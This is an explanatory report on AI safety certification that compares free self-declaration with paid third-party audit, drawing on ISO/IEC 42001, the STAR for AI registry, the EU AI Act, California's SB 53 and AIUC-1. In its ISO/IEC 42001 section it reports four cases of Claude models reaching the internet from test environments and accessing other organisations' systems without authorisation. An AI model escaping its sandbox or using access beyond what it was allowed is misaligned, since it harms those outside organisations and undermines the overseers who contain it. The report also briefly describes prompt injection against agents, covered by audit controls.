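# Self-certification and third-party audit for AI safety standards, and what certification marks and registries in other industries show

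## What a safety certificate claims, who issues it and who pays

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Electrical goods, food factories, welders and cloud storage services all go through it, and AI developers have begun to. A developer that wants customers, insurers or regulators to believe it meets a safety standard has two basic options. It can issue a self-declaration, its own statement that it complies, which is usually free and involves no outside check beforehand. Or it can pay for a third-party audit, in which a body that neither made the system nor buys it examines the system against stated criteria. A developer that passes receives a certificate and often a licence to display a certification mark, a protected sign that its owner lets others use once they have met the criteria.

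People disagree about whether to trust self-certification or third-party audit, and the disagreement matters most for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A certificate means less than the word suggests. The common vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2020), whose joint standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission carry the prefix ISO/IEC. In that vocabulary, a certificate is a "statement of conformity", which means that somebody has reviewed evidence and concluded that an object fulfils specified requirements. The statement's scope is the range of objects or characteristics it covers. ISO adds that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A certificate with a narrow scope and soft requirements can therefore be accurate and still be of little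 use to a buyer.

### First, second and third parties

ISO sorts assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the object being assessed, or is itself that object, does the checking. In a second-party assessment, the checker has an interest in using the object, as when a customer sends inspectors to a supplier. In a third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the object. A first-party statement is called a declaration and a third-party statement is called a certification, while second-party statements have no special name.

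An outside consultant who runs an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work. ISO also counts investors as first parties. Regulators who apply consumer protection law are second parties, alongside purchasers and consumer groups, because they represent users.

The definitions do not depend on who pays. A developer can choose its auditor and negotiate and pay the fee, and the audit is still a third-party audit as long as the developer does not control the auditor. ISO uses a separate term, impartiality, for objectivity about the outcome. It defines independence only as freedom from another's control or authority, so an independent auditor could still want the client to pass.

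### Products, management systems and people

Certifiers attest to different kinds of things, and people can easily misread a safety mark if they do not know which kind it covers.

A product certificate concerns the thing itself. Energy Star, the US label for efficient appliances, is the familiar case: as NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) explains, companies may put the label on products that meet strict energy performance requirements. (NTIA is the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, and it was looking for models that AI certification could copy.)

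A management system certificate covers an organisation's policies, its assignment of responsibilities, and its procedures for finding and correcting faults. ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry for the frontier developer in a public registry of AI and cloud assurance, lists one item, ISO/IEC 42001, dated 21 October 2025. A buyer can infer that Anthropic has a system for governing its AI development that meets the standard. The entry is not evidence that any particular model passed a safety test, because the standard does not set one.

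The Certification Working Group, a panel of academics, auditors and companies, examined early AI governance standards in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024). It observed that these standards cover how organisations make and carry out decisions, but not what the decisions should aim for, such as safety, efficiency or profit. The group considered this a real gap and wanted governments to set the aims, because it did not think standards committees were the right place to do so.

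Other certificates attest to a person's competence, which is tested by an examination. The Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit that keeps the registry just mentioned, offers individuals a Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate. Employing people who hold it reflects on a company's staff but doesn't directly show anything about its systems.

### Five roles, and how they combine

Any certification scheme has five roles. The standard owner writes the criteria and often licenses the mark. The certifier decides whether an applicant passes and issues the certificate. The accreditor formally checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. The registry keeper publishes a list of certificates with each one's holder, scope and current status. The payer covers the costs.

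The accreditor is the least visible of these. Most countries with a developed system have a national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain. UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation* directs certifiers to the ISO standard for the type of certificate they want to issue. Accreditors also evaluate one another. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), which replaced the two older international umbrella bodies on 1 January, relies on this peer evaluation so that one country can accept certificates from another. No higher body evaluates the accreditors. According to ISO, an accreditor's authority can come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the standard owner.

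Nothing requires five separate bodies. ISO states that a scheme's owner may also be its certifier. The Green Building Council of Australia, which runs the Green Star rating for buildings, sells its services as a bundle. According to its *Certification fees*, the charge covers a technical coordinator, an introductory workshop on request, five technical questions and a licence to use the trade mark after certification. In AI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company is behind AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). A Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026) describes the company as certifying, auditing and insuring such agents.

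The applicant usually pays, whether the certifier is public or private. NIST, the US government's standards institute, recovers the costs of its validation programme for encryption products from the companies that apply. Its 2026 price list includes a $19,000 fee for a module at the highest of four security levels. NIST still differs from a private certifier because applicants cannot go to a competitor instead.

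Writing standards and preparing to certify also take money before any audit begins. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, companies and charities donate experts' time to write standards, and certifiers build tools and train staff before they have clients, but all of them hold back until they see likely demand. Philanthropy can fund this work when the market does not. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving is the founding benefactor of CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*, a project to write auditable controls against the gravest AI risks. The audited companies therefore do not fund the drafting of the criteria, though they may later pay for audits. Pilot audits are planned for 2027, and the project is due to be completed that December.

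### From application to withdrawal

Management system certification has the most settled routine. IAS (2021), an American accreditor, describes it in slides on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. After receiving an application, the certifier considers whether it is competent to do the work, how much time the audit will need and whether anything threatens its impartiality, then accepts or declines. If it declines, it must record the reasons and tell the client.

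The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mostly read documents to see whether the organisation has the required system on paper and is ready for a full examination. In stage 2, they interview staff, sample records and watch work to find evidence that people follow the system. The organisation must deal with any nonconformities they find, meaning requirements it does not meet. The certifier then makes its certification decision, which starts a three-year cycle.

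During those three years the certifier makes surveillance visits to check that the holder still complies. The American audit firm Schellman begins its first surveillance audit within twelve months of the certification decision and conducts the second in the following calendar year, according to its *ISO Certification Services Processes*. Clients must also disclose significant changes in their organisation. A recertification audit takes place before the certificate expires, early enough to leave time to fix any problems. The German certifier TÜV NORD's *Description of the certification process* (2026) sets out the same sequence for more than a dozen standards, from quality management to medical devices.

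A certifier can also suspend a certificate, reduce its scope or withdraw it. All three actions appear in the clause headings of ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2014) and in the rules for certifying people in ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025). Suspension is temporary, and the holder can regain the certificate. Reduction of scope removes only the site or activity that no longer complies. Withdrawal, or revocation, cancels the certificate before its expiry date. Holders can appeal these decisions. A certifier may also carry out "special audits" outside the normal timetable after a serious complaint or a major change.

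Annual visits suit a bottling plant better than an AI developer, which may replace its model, the surrounding software and the safeguards several times between visits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion that was right on the day of the audit may mislead within days or weeks. They propose that auditors attach explicit conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when a condition fails. They also propose combining periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, with automated monitoring of the parts that change fast. A management system certificate avoids some of the problem because procedures last longer than model versions, but it does so by making a weaker claim.

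### A ladder with one registry

The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR scheme, which began with cloud computing, includes both self-certification and third-party audit. The older programme page, *Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk (STAR)*, describes two levels. At Level 1, a cloud provider fills in a questionnaire about its security controls, at no charge, and updates it every year. At Level 2, an outside firm audits the provider, and the listing expires after one or three years, depending on the type of audit. Both levels appear in the same public registry.

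In October 2025 the Alliance introduced STAR for AI, which uses the same design with a new set of criteria, the AI Controls Matrix. The matrix has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with 320 questions for the developer to answer, according to *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* by the audit firm Linford & Co.

The Cloud Security Alliance now offers an intermediate step between the free questionnaire and the audit. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported that the quality of Level 1 submissions had varied and that customers often had to interpret them. In response, the Alliance introduced Valid-AI-ted, software that grades the questionnaire and awards a badge for a passing score. Cloud Security Alliance's *Submit to the STAR Registry* lists the price as $595, or free for corporate members, including up to ten attempts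 within a year with detailed feedback. A developer could fail nine times and pass on the tenth by improving either its controls or its answers. The software works from the developer's own submission, so it can catch a vague or incomplete account much more easily than a false one.

| Role | STAR for AI Level 1 | STAR for AI Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard owner | Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud Security Alliance |
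| Certifier | None; the Alliance's software grades the answers of developers who want the badge | A commercial audit firm |
| Accreditor | None | An accreditation body, with extra requirements from the Alliance |
| Registry keeper | Cloud Security Alliance | Cloud Security Alliance |
| Payer | Nobody for the basic listing; the developer for the badge, unless it is a corporate member | The developer, which pays both the auditor and the Alliance |

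Commercial firms carry out the Level 2 audits, and the developer pays both the auditor and the Alliance. The Alliance charges a certificate fee, which ranges from €600 for an organisation of up to ten people to €12,000 for one with more than 1,500, and uses the proceeds to fund the programme. Several of the auditors listed in Cloud Security Alliance's *Certified STAR Auditors* also advertise consulting or advisory work.

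What the higher level certifies has already changed once. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it on 20 November 2025, with Microsoft and Zendesk as the first holders, a developer needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a questionnaire that had passed Valid-AI-ted. An outside auditor had therefore examined the management system, but the developer itself answered the questions about the AI controls, and software graded the answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) let a developer answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented them with a repair plan and a target date. The Alliance called this an initial version. By March 2026 it had issued its *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026), which treats the AI certification as an extension of the ISO audit, so the certifier now assesses the AI controls too.

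Buyers have to open a listing to see what a "Level 2" label is based on. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* bases its Level 2 entry on the machine-graded questionnaire plus ISO/IEC 42001, the formula used at launch. A developer whose auditor checked the AI controls one by one gets the same label. The Level 1 wording is also loose. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* offers a "Level 1 certification", which ISO would call a declaration, to developers that no third party has audited.

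### How much a buyer learns from a mark

Suppose a buyer knows nothing about a developer except that it has declared compliance, or that it has passed an audit. How confident should the buyer be that the developer really complies? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

chance of compliance, given the mark = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

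In this formula, p is the share of developers who comply, a is the share of compliers who get the mark, and b is the share of non-compliers who get it. All the figures that follow are invented to show how the formula behaves.

Suppose that 60 of 100 developers comply with a safety standard and 40 do not. If all 60 compliant developers declare compliance, and so do 80% of the others, a buyer sees 92 declarations, of which 60 are true. A developer that declares compliance then has a 65% chance of being compliant, only slightly above the 60% for developers overall. If an auditor instead examines all 100 and passes 95% of the compliant developers and 20% of the rest, 57 compliant and 8 non-compliant developers pass, so a developer that passes has an 88% chance of being compliant. But if the auditor depends on its clients for income, and that pressure leads it to pass 70% of the non-compliant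 developers, 28 of them pass alongside the same 57 compliant ones, and the chance falls to 67%.

| What the buyer sees | Compliers who get it | Non-compliers who get it | Chance that the developer complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free declaration | 100% | 80% | 65% |
| Pass from a strict auditor | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| Pass from a pressured auditor | 95% | 70% | 67% |

The pressured audit is two percentage points more reliable than the free declaration, but someone has paid for the audit. If the auditor passed 76% of non-compliers, the two would be equally reliable.

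How strongly a pass indicates compliance depends on the ratio of a to b, which is how many times more likely a compliant developer is to pass than a non-compliant one. The audit's thoroughness, its expense and the length of its report matter only if they change that ratio. A pass is also weaker evidence when fewer developers comply. If only 20 developers in 100 complied, the strict auditor would pass 19 of them along with 16 of the other 80, so only 54% of the developers that passed would be compliant. This is a reason for caution about passes under a new standard that few firms meet yet.

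The prospect of a penalty could make a free declaration as informative as the strict audit. If it cut the share of non-compliers who declare compliance from 80% to 20%, a declaration would mean an 88% chance of compliance, the same as under the audit.

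## The case for free self-declaration backed by enforcement

Supporters of self-declaration argue that the prospect of a penalty can deter false claims. They want a public standard that any developer can adopt at no charge, a signed statement that others can later use against the signer, and an authority that looks for false statements and punishes them. The authority would check only some products, after they reach the market, so not every honest firm would have to pay for an examination meant mainly to catch dishonest ones.

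### Cost, knowledge and liability

Supporters expect a free standard to spread fastest. A firm can adopt it before any customer demands proof, whereas every new adopter of an audited standard needs an auditor's time, and AI auditors are scarce. BSA (2025), a trade association for business software companies, pointed to this shortage in a letter opposing a California bill on AI auditors, writing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and sufficient resources. It still supported laws that would make companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk uses themselves. BSA had a financial interest in opposing the bill, since its members, who include Microsoft and OpenAI, might have had to pay for the audits. But the shortage is real in Europe too, as the EU's timetable shows below.

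Audits are hardest for small firms to afford. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy institute, expects large companies to absorb the cost of meeting both the ISO standard for AI management and its new European counterpart, while small vendors may struggle to pay consultants and auditors. If a law or a big customer requires an audit, some of those vendors will drop out and leave the market to the largest developers.

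Supporters also argue that the developer knows its system best. Its staff chose the training data, ran the internal tests and saw the failures, while an auditor sees only part of that over a few weeks. BSA adds that technology and threats can change so quickly that traditional approaches to compliance stop working, which favours a process the company runs continuously.

A developer's knowledge helps the public only if the developer reports it truthfully, and liability is meant to give it a reason to do so. A false statement can bring fines, lawsuits and an order to withdraw the product. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets injured people claim compensation without proving negligence. But a court cannot take more from a firm than the firm has, so liability deters a developer worth €10 million no more strongly from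 causing €10 billion of damage than from causing €10 million. For catastrophic risks, supporters of self-declaration therefore need an enforcer who acts before the damage occurs.

### The supplier's declaration and the CE mark

The basic legal form of self-declaration is the supplier's declaration of conformity, which, according to NIST, rests on tests, inspections or audits by the supplier or by others on its behalf. The supplier holds this evidence. The international standard has one part on the declaration and another on the documents that must support it. ISO allows declarations about management systems as well as products, so an AI developer could declare conformity for its safety procedures or for a model.

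Regulators often accept self-declaration only for lower-risk products. According to NIST, the US telecommunications regulator accepted a declaration alone for certain digital devices, but for personal computers it also required test results from an accredited laboratory. Radio transmitters need a certificate from an approved private body, which must later test samples taken from the supplier or the market.

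The CE mark on many of the toys, chargers, machines and other products sold in the European Union is the manufacturer's own claim, not an official approval. The manufacturer designs the product to meet the legal requirements, compiles technical documentation, carries out the prescribed assessment, signs a declaration and applies the mark. The British government's model *Declaration of Conformity* follows the same pattern. It includes a type, batch or serial number and a statement that the manufacturer issues the document under its "sole responsibility", so an authority can identify which goods it covers and which firm to pursue. Riskier products must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work.

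### American cars

Car makers in the United States have certified their own vehicles since the late 1960s. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the maker attaches a permanent label to each vehicle, certifying that it meets the federal safety standards in force when it was built. Unlike European authorities, the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve models before sale.

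The Act requires standards to be stated in objective terms. The frontal crash standard, for instance, specifies the speed, barrier, dummies and maximum injury readings. A manufacturer may rely on its own tests and simulations, but it may not certify a vehicle if, with reasonable care, it would have had reason to know the certificate was false.

NHTSA buys new cars from dealers, so makers can't supply specially prepared ones, and pays laboratories to run the official tests. If a car fails and an investigation confirms the fault, the maker must notify owners and repair, replace or buy back the vehicles at its own expense. The maker can trace owners through the identification number on every car. NHTSA can also order a recall for a safety defect that doesn't violate any standard, which is useful when technology changes faster than the rules. Fines for a related series of violations can exceed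 $100 million.

Parts of this would transfer to AI. A regulator could test a chatbot through an ordinary customer account, as NHTSA buys cars from dealers, although the developer might change the model the next day. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a recall would be quicker than for cars because the developer can switch the model off for everyone. If users have downloaded the model, nobody can reliably recall every copy.

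### What a declaration needs behind it

According to NIST, organisations generally use declarations when failure would have minor consequences, when there are suitable penalties for selling non-compliant products, and/or when there is a way to remove those products from the market. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) turns this into questions for US regulators. They ask how high the risk of non-compliance is, whether there is a science-based way to determine compliance, what the industry's record is, whether liability and penalties deter, and how likely a recall is. The answers help an agency find its "confidence point" by weighing the risk and consequences of failure against the cost of proving compliance.

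In practice the legal forms share three needs:

| Form | Defined test | Traceable product | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's declaration for US digital devices | Limits on radio interference | Device identification | Federal Communications Commission |
| CE marking without a notified body | A technical standard, where one exists | Type, batch or serial number | National market surveillance authorities |
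| US car certification | Federal standards with set procedures | Vehicle identification number | NHTSA |

An accused firm can always argue that it read the requirement differently if there is no defined test. Products must also be traceable, or a regulator that finds a dangerous unit cannot locate the others. The regulator needs a budget as well as legal powers, because it will rarely have grounds to recall a product if it cannot afford to buy and test them.

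NIST notes that US law requires independent testing for children's products, as well as penalties, import checks and a recall system. Frontier AI also fails the condition that the consequences be minor, at least for the catastrophic risks that worry regulators, so self-declaration for those risks has to rely entirely on penalties and removal.

### Two routes in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends CE marking to high-risk AI systems. These include systems for listed uses such as hiring and border control, and some safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself and has separate obligations, but a hiring tool built on one falls under these rules. Under the Act, the company that puts its name on the system is called the provider.

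The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out assessment procedures that depend on how the AI is used. In seven of the eight listed areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses itself without a notified body. In the eighth, biometrics, it may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or official substitutes for them. Otherwise it must go to a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the existing procedure for the product.

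A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard against the Act and then submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to show why.

Self-assessment, which the Act calls internal control, has three steps, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI*:

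1. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It examines its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and cybersecurity.
3. It checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

The provider then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and, for most listed uses, registers the system in an EU database. Annex VI adds no test of its own, so how rigorous the assessment is depends on the provider's documentation and any standard it has followed.

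The other route, in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, brings in an outsider:

1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it has not lodged the same application with another.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data where relevant. It can demand more evidence, and if the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run its own.
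4. It issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data were at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.
5. It carries out periodic audits and assesses changes that could affect compliance.

Even here, the provider still knows more about its model than the notified body does, because the notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

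Both routes require a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial. The Commission may also move the seven self-assessed areas to the notified-body route, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Self-declaration under the Act can therefore be revised if it performs badly.

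Amendments in 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed some details. If the relevant product law does not otherwise require an outside assessment, a manufacturer does not need one merely because its product contains a high-risk AI component. Smaller firms may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. When a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model and that system needs an outside assessment, the Commission, with some exceptions, entrusts the work to a notified body and the company pays for it. A frontier developer selling its own biometric system would then no longer be able to choose its assessor.

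### Later dates and missing standards

None of these obligations on high-risk systems applies yet. The amendments postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late standards and the slow creation of national governance and conformity assessment frameworks.

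The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to appear, which covers quality management systems. It took effect on 14 October 2026 through its citation in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public portal on standards and quality, lists the standards for risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as unfinished.

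A provider can follow a recognised standard for its procedures, but not yet for most properties of the system. If the AI Act's obligations applied today, a company selling a hiring tool would assess itself against broad legal wording, and an authority would find it hard to prove most declarations false. A biometrics company would have to use a notified body, because the standards that would permit self-assessment do not exist. The designation of notified bodies is also late. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that the procedures for designating them under the Act might not begin until early 2027.

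### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies self-declaration to frontier developers. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, above $500 million.

Such a developer must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The framework must also cover safeguards, the security of unreleased models, the use of outside evaluators and incident response. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons,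 within 30 days. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law does not require an outside audit. It also protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

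Under SB 53, unlike car certification, each developer writes the standard it must meet. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but two developers can both comply while taking very different precautions. It can also penalise precision, because a developer that promises a particular test before every release is more likely to clearly break its promise than one that promises "appropriate" testing. A regulator can check a car by buying one from a dealer, but the attorney general has no equivalent way to check a developer's framework, because much of what it promises happens inside the company. Enforcement will depend heavily on employees, incident reports and inconsistencies in published documents.

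### What a declaration costs beside an audit

Signing a declaration is free, but the work that makes it true can be expensive. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in added compliance costs per system for certain high-risk systems. The text of a standard may also cost money. The German standards body DIN (2026) listed the draft EU quality management standard from €149.80.

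| Expense | Price | Who faces it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of the EU quality management standard | From €149.80 | Any provider that wants the text |
| Compliance for one high-risk AI system in the EU | €23,850 to €40,400 | Providers on either route |
| Basic STAR listing | Free | Developers that declare |
| Machine-graded STAR badge | $595, or free for corporate members | Developers that declare and want the badge |
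| STAR certificate fee | €600 to €12,000, plus the auditor's own fee | Developers that choose an audit |
| US government validation of an encryption module at the highest security level | $19,000, plus laboratory testing | Companies that need the validation |

Audit firms usually quote privately, so the total price of an AI audit is hard to establish, but the published charges support the complaint about small firms. The STAR certificate fee per employee is €60 for a company of ten and about €8 for a company of just over 1,500.

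Self-declaration saves an honest firm the auditor's fee. A firm that declares falsely saves more, because it also skips the compliance work.

### When a false declaration does not pay

Suppose a firm saves an amount *c* by not complying, the chance of discovery is *q*, and discovery would cost it *L* in fines, damages and lost sales. If *q* is greater than *c ÷ L*, a false declaration loses the firm money on average, so a firm that cares only about money will tell the truth.

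On the EU's figures, this threshold can vary greatly with the size of the firm. For breaches of a provider's duties on high-risk systems, the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If a large firm could save €40,400 by skipping compliance work and expected a €15 million fine if caught, a 0.27% chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €60,000, so the chance of discovery would have to exceed 67% to deter it from seeking the same saving. The lower cap protects small firms from ruin but also weakens their incentive to make honest declarations. Lawsuits and a forced withdrawal would add to the loss, while a fine below the maximum would reduce it.

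Providers have a stronger temptation to make a false declaration when their system cannot meet the standard at all, because honesty would mean giving up its sales. If those sales brought in €5 million in profit, even the €15 million fine would deter a provider only if the chance of discovery were above one in three. Under SB 53, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any developer large enough to face the law's main duties. Much of the deterrence would therefore have to come from lost customers, bad publicity and penalties for repeated violations.

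If supporters of self-declaration are right, declarations will be mostly true wherever false ones are likely to be caught. A carmaker's claim that its car protects a dummy at a set speed should be reliable, because NHTSA can buy the car and crash it. An AI developer's claim that it followed its internal review before releasing a model should be less reliable, unless employees can safely report a breach. Energy Star in its early years and Safe Harbor, a privacy scheme for American companies handling European data, both accepted declarations with little checking, so by the same reasoning many of those declarations should have been false.

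## The case for an audited mark that the developer pays for

Declarations work badly when outsiders cannot check them, and much of what matters for AI safety happens inside the company. Supporters of paid audits point out that a hospital choosing an AI scheduling assistant cannot read the developer's incident log or interview its engineers, and probably has nobody on staff who could judge the developer's tests. A specialist auditor under a confidentiality agreement can do all of this, and a mark lets every buyer use the result.

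### Why supporters want the developer to pay

One audit can replace many smaller checks. Suppose that 200 customers each spend 20 hours questioning the same developer before they buy, for a total of 4,000 hours spent mostly on the same questions. An auditor could examine the developer far more thoroughly in 400 hours, but no single customer has much reason to pay for that, because the other 199 would benefit for free. The developer gains from all 200 sales, so supporters think it should pay. It can recover the fee through its prices, so that the buyers who rely on the mark bear the cost instead of taxpayers.

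Charging developers for the audit also helps buyers identify those with sound controls. A developer with sound controls can expect to pass on the first attempt, while one with poor controls must also pay to fix them, or pay for an audit it fails. Because the mark costs more for developers with poor controls, it is informative even to a buyer who knows nothing about the technology, provided that the auditor is willing to fail a paying client.

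Supporters expect auditors to be willing to fail the developers that pay them, because an auditor's business depends almost entirely on its reputation. This incentive is stronger for an auditor with more clients. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor always loses a client it fails, that all clients are equally profitable, and that an auditor caught passing a bad developer loses half of its other clients. An auditor with 200 clients would then risk about 100 of them to keep one, so passing the bad developer would lose it money on average if the chance of being caught were above about 1%. An auditor with three clients would risk one to keep one, so it would be no worse off even if it were certain to be caught.

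Few companies build the most capable models, so a firm that audits only frontier developers would depend on a few clients. A large accounting firm has far more business to lose if a lenient audit damages its reputation, which is a reason to bring such firms into AI auditing if they can learn the technical work.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The most established audited certificate in AI is the one for ISO/IEC 42001, which dates from December 2023. An organisation that wants to meet it has to do seven things:

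1. Define the scope: which parts of the organisation and which AI activities the system covers, and whether the organisation develops AI, provides it or uses it.
2. Adopt an AI policy, approved by top management, and assign responsibility for carrying it out.
3. Assess the risks, using its own criteria for what is acceptable, and separately assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society.
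4. Choose controls to treat those risks, compare them with the 38 controls in the standard's annex, and write a Statement of Applicability that justifies each inclusion and exclusion.
5. Put the plan into practice with competent staff, and keep records.
6. Check the results through monitoring, internal audits and reviews by top management.
7. Correct any failures and deal with their causes.

The annex covers topics such as where training data comes from, how systems are tested before release, incident reporting and supplier relations. According to BriefGlance's *PwC Canada Launches ISO 42001 Certification to Define AI Trust*, the work includes evaluating data sources for bias and testing how well models withstand drift and manipulation.

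The third step leaves the most room for judgement. One chatbot developer might tolerate one harmful answer in every thousand conversations, and another only one in every million. Both could pass, as long as each had set its criteria by a documented method, applied them and acted on the results.

### How the audit proceeds

An audit against ISO/IEC 42001 follows the usual two stages and three-year cycle for management systems. In stage 1, the auditors read the developer's scope, AI policy, risk assessment and Statement of Applicability. They also check that the developer has done an internal audit and a management review, so one that has only just written its procedures is unlikely to be ready.

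In stage 2 the auditors might choose a recent model release, ask for its impact assessment, compare the assessment's date with the launch date, and ask the engineer who approved the release what would have happened if a test had failed. They can do this for only a sample of releases. If a developer skipped the assessment for 20 of its 40 releases, auditors who pick five at random have only a 2% chance of missing the problem. If it skipped the assessment for four, they have a 57% chance. Such audits are therefore much better at finding a procedure that staff routinely ignore than one they ignore occasionally, and in AI safety even a single skipped check could matter.

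Auditors grade the faults they find as major or minor nonconformities. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its purpose, and the certifier must verify the repair before issuing a certificate. If the certifier cannot verify it within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat that stage. A minor nonconformity requires only an acceptable repair plan, so the certifier can issue a new certificate while known faults remain. Someone outside the audit team makes the final decision.

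The certifier makes yearly surveillance visits to follow up earlier faults, complaints and changes at the developer, and to check how it uses the mark in its advertising. The recertification audit covers the whole system and its performance over the cycle. A developer that misses the expiry date has six months to complete the remaining work; otherwise, the certifier must repeat at least stage 2.

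An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not certify how a model behaves. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases by the end of September 2026 in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. That was less than a year after the date on Anthropic's registry entry for the standard. The incidents do not show that the certificate was wrong, because reporting failures is consistent with having a system for correcting them, but a buyer would have been wrong to read it as a promise about Claude's conduct.

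### Who may certify

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard behind the two-stage audit, also restricts the certifier's other business. A certifier may not advise a client on the management system it certifies, and if it has carried out a client's internal audits, it must wait at least two years before certifying that system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems. The people who review applications, conduct audits and make certification decisions must know about AI and its risks, and the certifier must allow enough audit time for the client's size and the complexity of its AI work. The standard addresses the worry that an auditor experienced in factory quality systems could audit an AI laboratory under ISO/IEC 42001 without understanding it.

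Accreditation began before these rules existed. ANAB, an American accreditor, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to Schellman in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba, a Californian accounting firm, the following May. More accounting firms have since entered the market, including Aprio, whose accreditation O'Bannon (2026) reported in July. In Britain, UKAS was still running a pilot in September 2025.

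A certifier can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation, because ISO neither issues certificates nor licenses those who do. So a buyer has to look for the accreditor's name on the certificate as well as the certifier's.

### AIUC-1 and the testing of agents

AIUC-1 involves testing the product, so it is closer to what most buyers probably imagine when they see a safety mark. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched the standard in 2025. Schellman reports that a consortium of more than 60 security leaders at large companies developed it, so potential buyers helped choose the criteria.

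Agents create risks that chatbots do not. Schellman gives the example of a wrong decision that sets off further actions across connected systems before anyone can correct it. The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The security controls address attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The risks covered under reliability include invented answers and unsafe use of software tools, and those under society include misuse of the agent for cyberattacks.

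Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes the process. The vendor decides which agent to submit and chooses an auditor. AIUC runs the technical tests, while the auditor collects evidence about the other controls and writes the report. AIUC then issues the certificate. The audit takes place every year, with technical retests every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly.

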